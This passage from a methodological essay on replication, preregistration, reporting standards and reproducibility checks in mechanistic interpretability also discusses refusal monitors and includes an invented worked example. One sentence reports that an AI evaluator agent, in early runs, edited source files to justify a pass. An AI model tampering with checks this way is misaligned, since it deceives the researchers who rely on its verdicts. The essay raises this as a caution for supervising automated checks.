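It is hard to tell from this alone why the finding did not carry over, because the models were far smaller and the transcoders were narrower. Jacopin also had to find features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic had traced them back from a completed poem. To test for the effect without transcoders, Jacopin copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12).

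This rules out a large effect in Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested. The old rhyme word was still in the prompt, so the model could have improvised by rereading it at the end of the line. A plan that the model could rebuild from that word would also survive the patch. The claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku may still be entirely correct. Jacopin sensibly describes the result as a limit on the original finding rather than a refutation, and cites Hanna and Ameisen, who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argued that it strengthens with model size.

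A replication is easier to interpret if it reproduces the original result before changing anything. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) does this with a study of how models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. It first tries to reproduce the original findings, then tests them on a larger model, a different prompt structure and prompts about particular subjects. If a finding holds in the original setup but fails with the new prompts, the change in prompts is the likely cause.

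### Choosing the criterion in advance

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for success before seeing the results. This makes p-hacking harder. It is less secure in interpretability than in medicine, because a researcher can run the experiment in an afternoon and register it the next day. But it at least gives readers a record of changes such as Wang and colleagues' switch to a different main criterion.

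A registered criterion can still be flawed. Jacopin registered a count of lines whose last word belonged to the injected rhyme group. In the Gemma case, this count rose from 21 of 720 lines to 38, too small a difference to meet the registered standard. Jacopin then realised that the count would include a line that began and ended with "around". After removing lines that ended with the injected word itself, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that chance easily explains.

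Jacopin labelled the recount exploratory and reported six versions of it, which is good practice, but one of the conclusions doesn't follow. Under the strictest version, which excludes every line containing "around", the count fell from 20 without steering to zero with it. Jacopin infers that steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced. However, this version excludes at least 703 of the 720 steered lines. At the unsteered rate, the remaining lines, at most 17, would be expected to produce about half a rhyme, so a count of zero is unsurprising. Readers can find this error only because the paper reports both sets of numbers.

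### Proposed reporting standards

Researchers have proposed several standards, but the field has not agreed on any of them. The broadest is the workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Authors would begin by specifying the behaviour and the inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. The error of an explanation e is then an average over the questions q:

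L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For refusal, each question might be whether the model still refuses a given prompt after the ablation of a given component, and the candidate explanations might be all circuits with at most 50 edges. If the best circuit is wrong on 30 per cent of the questions, no circuit of that size explains refusal well. If several circuits have the same low error, the authors should report them all.

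Authors would also report uncertainty, compare the result with null models, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The notation is optional. Authors can still choose questions that favour their explanation, but readers will be able to see that they did.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that circuits should have an average Jaccard index above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that each contains about 89 per cent of the other's edges. They want researchers whose circuits don't meet this minimum to add a caveat. They also ask for tests with other settings and strengths of intervention.

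The threshold suits claims about particular edges, but it's a poor test of whether a circuit explains anything. A program that returned the same useless edges every time would get a stability score of 1. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found would fall far below the threshold, although they worked on each other's data. A paper therefore has to report both the stability score and a measure of how well the circuit predicts the model's behavior.

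Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, concentrate on the step from an experimental result to a causal conclusion. They would require authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
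4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For a patching study, the assumptions might be that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the output score measures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues' experiments show that the assumption about dormant pathways can be tested. A norm of listing assumptions would take little effort to adopt, and a reviewer who saw that one listed would know to ask for the test.

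### What can an audit of abstracts show?

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers, in which one coder read the main texts. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, three did so with some caveats, and two distinguished the score from causal support. None of the ten had a separate section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part.

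The audit's papers were chosen deliberately, so it can't estimate how common these omissions are. Even if ten randomly drawn papers all lacked such a section, about a quarter of all papers might still have one. The text also unfairly criticizes a 2023 circuit paper for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised later.

Lin and Liu's extension to 30 papers adds much less than it appears to. They report that none of the papers contained a dedicated section on assumptions, but the two coders received only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract cannot show whether the main text has such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. One of the authors also checked 20 of these papers, but again used only abstracts, so this check has the same limitation.

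The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly, but it could equally show that abstracts are a bad place to look for them. The number of papers that gave a score in place of an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

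Lin and Liu acknowledge that the extension covers only what readers see first, and that the case for disclosure does not depend on the counts. That seems right. To measure the problem, researchers would take a random sample of papers and have at least two outside coders count assumptions throughout the full texts.

### Checking papers against their code

Even the full text may not match what the researchers ran. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a study, runs its code and completes a 23-item checklist. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Other AI agents had produced 20 of these, including ten attempts to replicate known results, and the other ten were code repositories from published human work. Their agent evaluated each piece three times, and a checklist item counted as failed if it failed in any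 run.

| Requirement | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Main results come with a measure of uncertainty | 80% |
| The code runs without errors | 73% |
| Rerun numbers are within 5% of the originals | 37% |
| Authors justify their main choices and conclusions | 23% |
| The rerun supports the same conclusions | 3% |

Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but the conclusions changed in only one of the 30. The failure rate overstates the problem because one of the items penalised repeated code, and the agents fixed many of the errors in their own research a few lines later.

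The figure for uncertainty should also be split between agent-made and human projects. All 20 agent-made projects failed to report error bars or tests properly, as did four of the ten human ones. Ten repositories are too few to say much about the field, since even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The result is much stronger evidence about AI-generated research.

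Some of the problems would have been very hard to find by reading. In one agent-made project, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 when the evaluator reran it, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. Another project's conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Among the human projects, a repository for a paper on erasing concepts lacked the code for the paper's probing and attack experiments.

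When Bai and colleagues gave their evaluator agent only the written report, its agreement with human experts on reproducibility fell from 81 to 26 per cent. It mostly marked projects it could not check as failures. With the code, it found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so automated checks need supervision too.

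Ninety per cent of projects passed the test of whether findings extend to new models, but the test was weak because the agent had three attempts and needed only one successful example. Passing is a useful sign that a finding is not confined to a single model, though it is much weaker evidence than a replication.

Agents can also reproduce papers from scratch. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that tried to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. Three human experts and two language models rated its work as more reliable than that of two existing systems. The ratings cover how well the system carried out the experiments, not whether the original findings held. As reproduction takes less time, researchers have less excuse for publishing code that nobody has rerun.

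### Review that continues after publication

The position paper *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) proposes a platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and people following the claim would get a warning if one of them failed.

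Their main example is a disagreement about how small networks learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their experiments were not comparable. This is a good argument for comparing methods directly, but a weaker one for a new platform, because ordinary publishing resolved the disagreement, though slowly.

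Lan and colleagues admit that the platform has no users yet. It would depend on people doing careful checks that bring little credit, and Lan and colleagues hope public portfolios of reviews will give them an incentive. Tracking what each claim depends on seems the most valuable part of the proposal, and authors could do this in their own papers without the platform.

### Should every study follow these rules?

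Exploratory research would suffer if it had to meet confirmatory standards. A researcher who browses thousands of features and notices one that seems to respond to deception has found a hypothesis worth testing, but could not have registered it in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption should end when the abstract presents the hypothesis as a finding. A paper that relies on the exemption should say how many features the researcher looked at and call the result exploratory. New prompts are usually easy enough to obtain that the same paper can also include a small confirmatory test.

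Another objection is that interpretability needs better methods more than better statistics, which is partly true. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, replacing a gradient approximation with real patches turned nearly useless circuits into accurate ones, and confidence intervals could not have done that. But the team needed a fair comparison to discover that real patches worked better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many improvements, such as control tasks and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time.

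Pragmatists would judge an explanation by whether it is useful. If steering makes a model safer, they see little need to establish the mechanism. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define good steering and check that the benchmark resembles real use. *Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness without a null model can also produce false findings. These replies show that usefulness needs measuring properly, but whether a useful tool also needs an established mechanism depends on the tool.

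### A monitor needs prediction and an edit needs a cause

A monitor reads a model's activations and flags, for example, a request that looks harmful. It doesn't change the model, so it only needs a pattern that continues to predict harm. In the toy adding network, a probe on h₁ would be a perfect monitor for i + j, even though editing h₁ does not change the output.

Researchers should therefore test a monitor on data like those it will process in use, including new topics, new languages and attempts to evade it. They also have to account for how rare the target is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful requests but also flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is correct, even though the monitor's balanced accuracy is 96.5 per cent.

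Causal evidence can still help with a monitor, because a signal that the model depends on may be more reliable on new data than one based on the vocabulary of harmful requests. But the developer can test the monitor's predictions on new data directly, and will need to retest them whenever the model changes.

An edit changes the relationships among the activations, so a pattern found in the unedited model may no longer hold. The developer needs to make the proposed change, measure its effect on new prompts and check what else it alters. Evidence from a different intervention is a weak substitute for this test, as Hase and colleagues found with causal tracing. To show that an edit is reliable, the developer needs evidence that it has the intended effect across the situations in which people will use the model, but doesn't need a complete account of the mechanism.

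### What should each claim require?

The following table is a synthesis of the evidence and proposals above, not an agreed standard.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What it still does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable at this layer | A probe that succeeds on new, properly grouped items and beats shuffled labels, plus a randomised network if the claim is that the model learned the property | "The model uses it" |
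| Decodability peaks here | A comparison of all layers on the same items, reported as the range of layers that could be the best, and repeated on new items | "The model computes it here" |
| This activation affects the behaviour | An intervention on new prompts, with an effect size, an interval, control directions of equal length and a check for side effects | "The model normally works this way" |
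| This is the mechanism | Named components with a stated role for each, correct predictions about interventions not used to find them, tests for dormant and backup pathways, a comparison with rival explanations, and agreement from a second method | "Other models work this way" |

A claim in one row doesn't require the claim in the row above. For example, an intervention can show that a layer affects behaviour even if probe accuracy peaks at a different layer. In any row, a claim that extends to other models or training runs needs replications in them.

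Suppose a draft abstract says that a chat model with 32 layers "computes refusal at layer 18". All the results below are invented.

The researcher trained a probe at each layer and tested it on 400 new prompts from 40 families. Balanced accuracy was highest at layer 18, at 94 per cent. This was higher than the largest score from each of 999 shuffled analyses and the scores from randomised copies of the model. Refusal is therefore decodable at layer 18, and training the model made it easier to decode there. But given these data, any layer from 15 to 22 could be the best, and layer 20 scored highest on a second set of prompts. The abstract can report a broad peak somewhat past the middle of the network.

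Next, the researcher added a refusal direction to the residual stream at layer 18. On new harmless prompts, refusals rose from 2 to 68 per cent, while no random direction of the same length raised them above 5 per cent. A direction for an unrelated task also had little effect, and the model's other answers remained normal. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal. However, the intervention works almost as well at layers 16 and 20, so the effect is not specific to layer 18.

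Patching the residual stream at layer 18 can't establish that layer 18 "computes" a signal, because it tests the work of all the earlier layers at once. To measure what layer 18 contributes, the researcher has to patch only the outputs of its own attention and MLP blocks. If this produces 4 per cent of the effect of patching the whole stream, and the figure stays low when the later layers are held fixed to prevent compensation, then layer 18 mostly passes on a signal that earlier layers wrote.

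The researcher could now report in the abstract that, in this version of the model, refusal is most readable between about layers 15 and 22, and that adding a direction at layer 18 makes the model refuse. To claim a mechanism, the researcher would have to find the components that write and read the refusal signal, then predict how changing each one would affect refusals.
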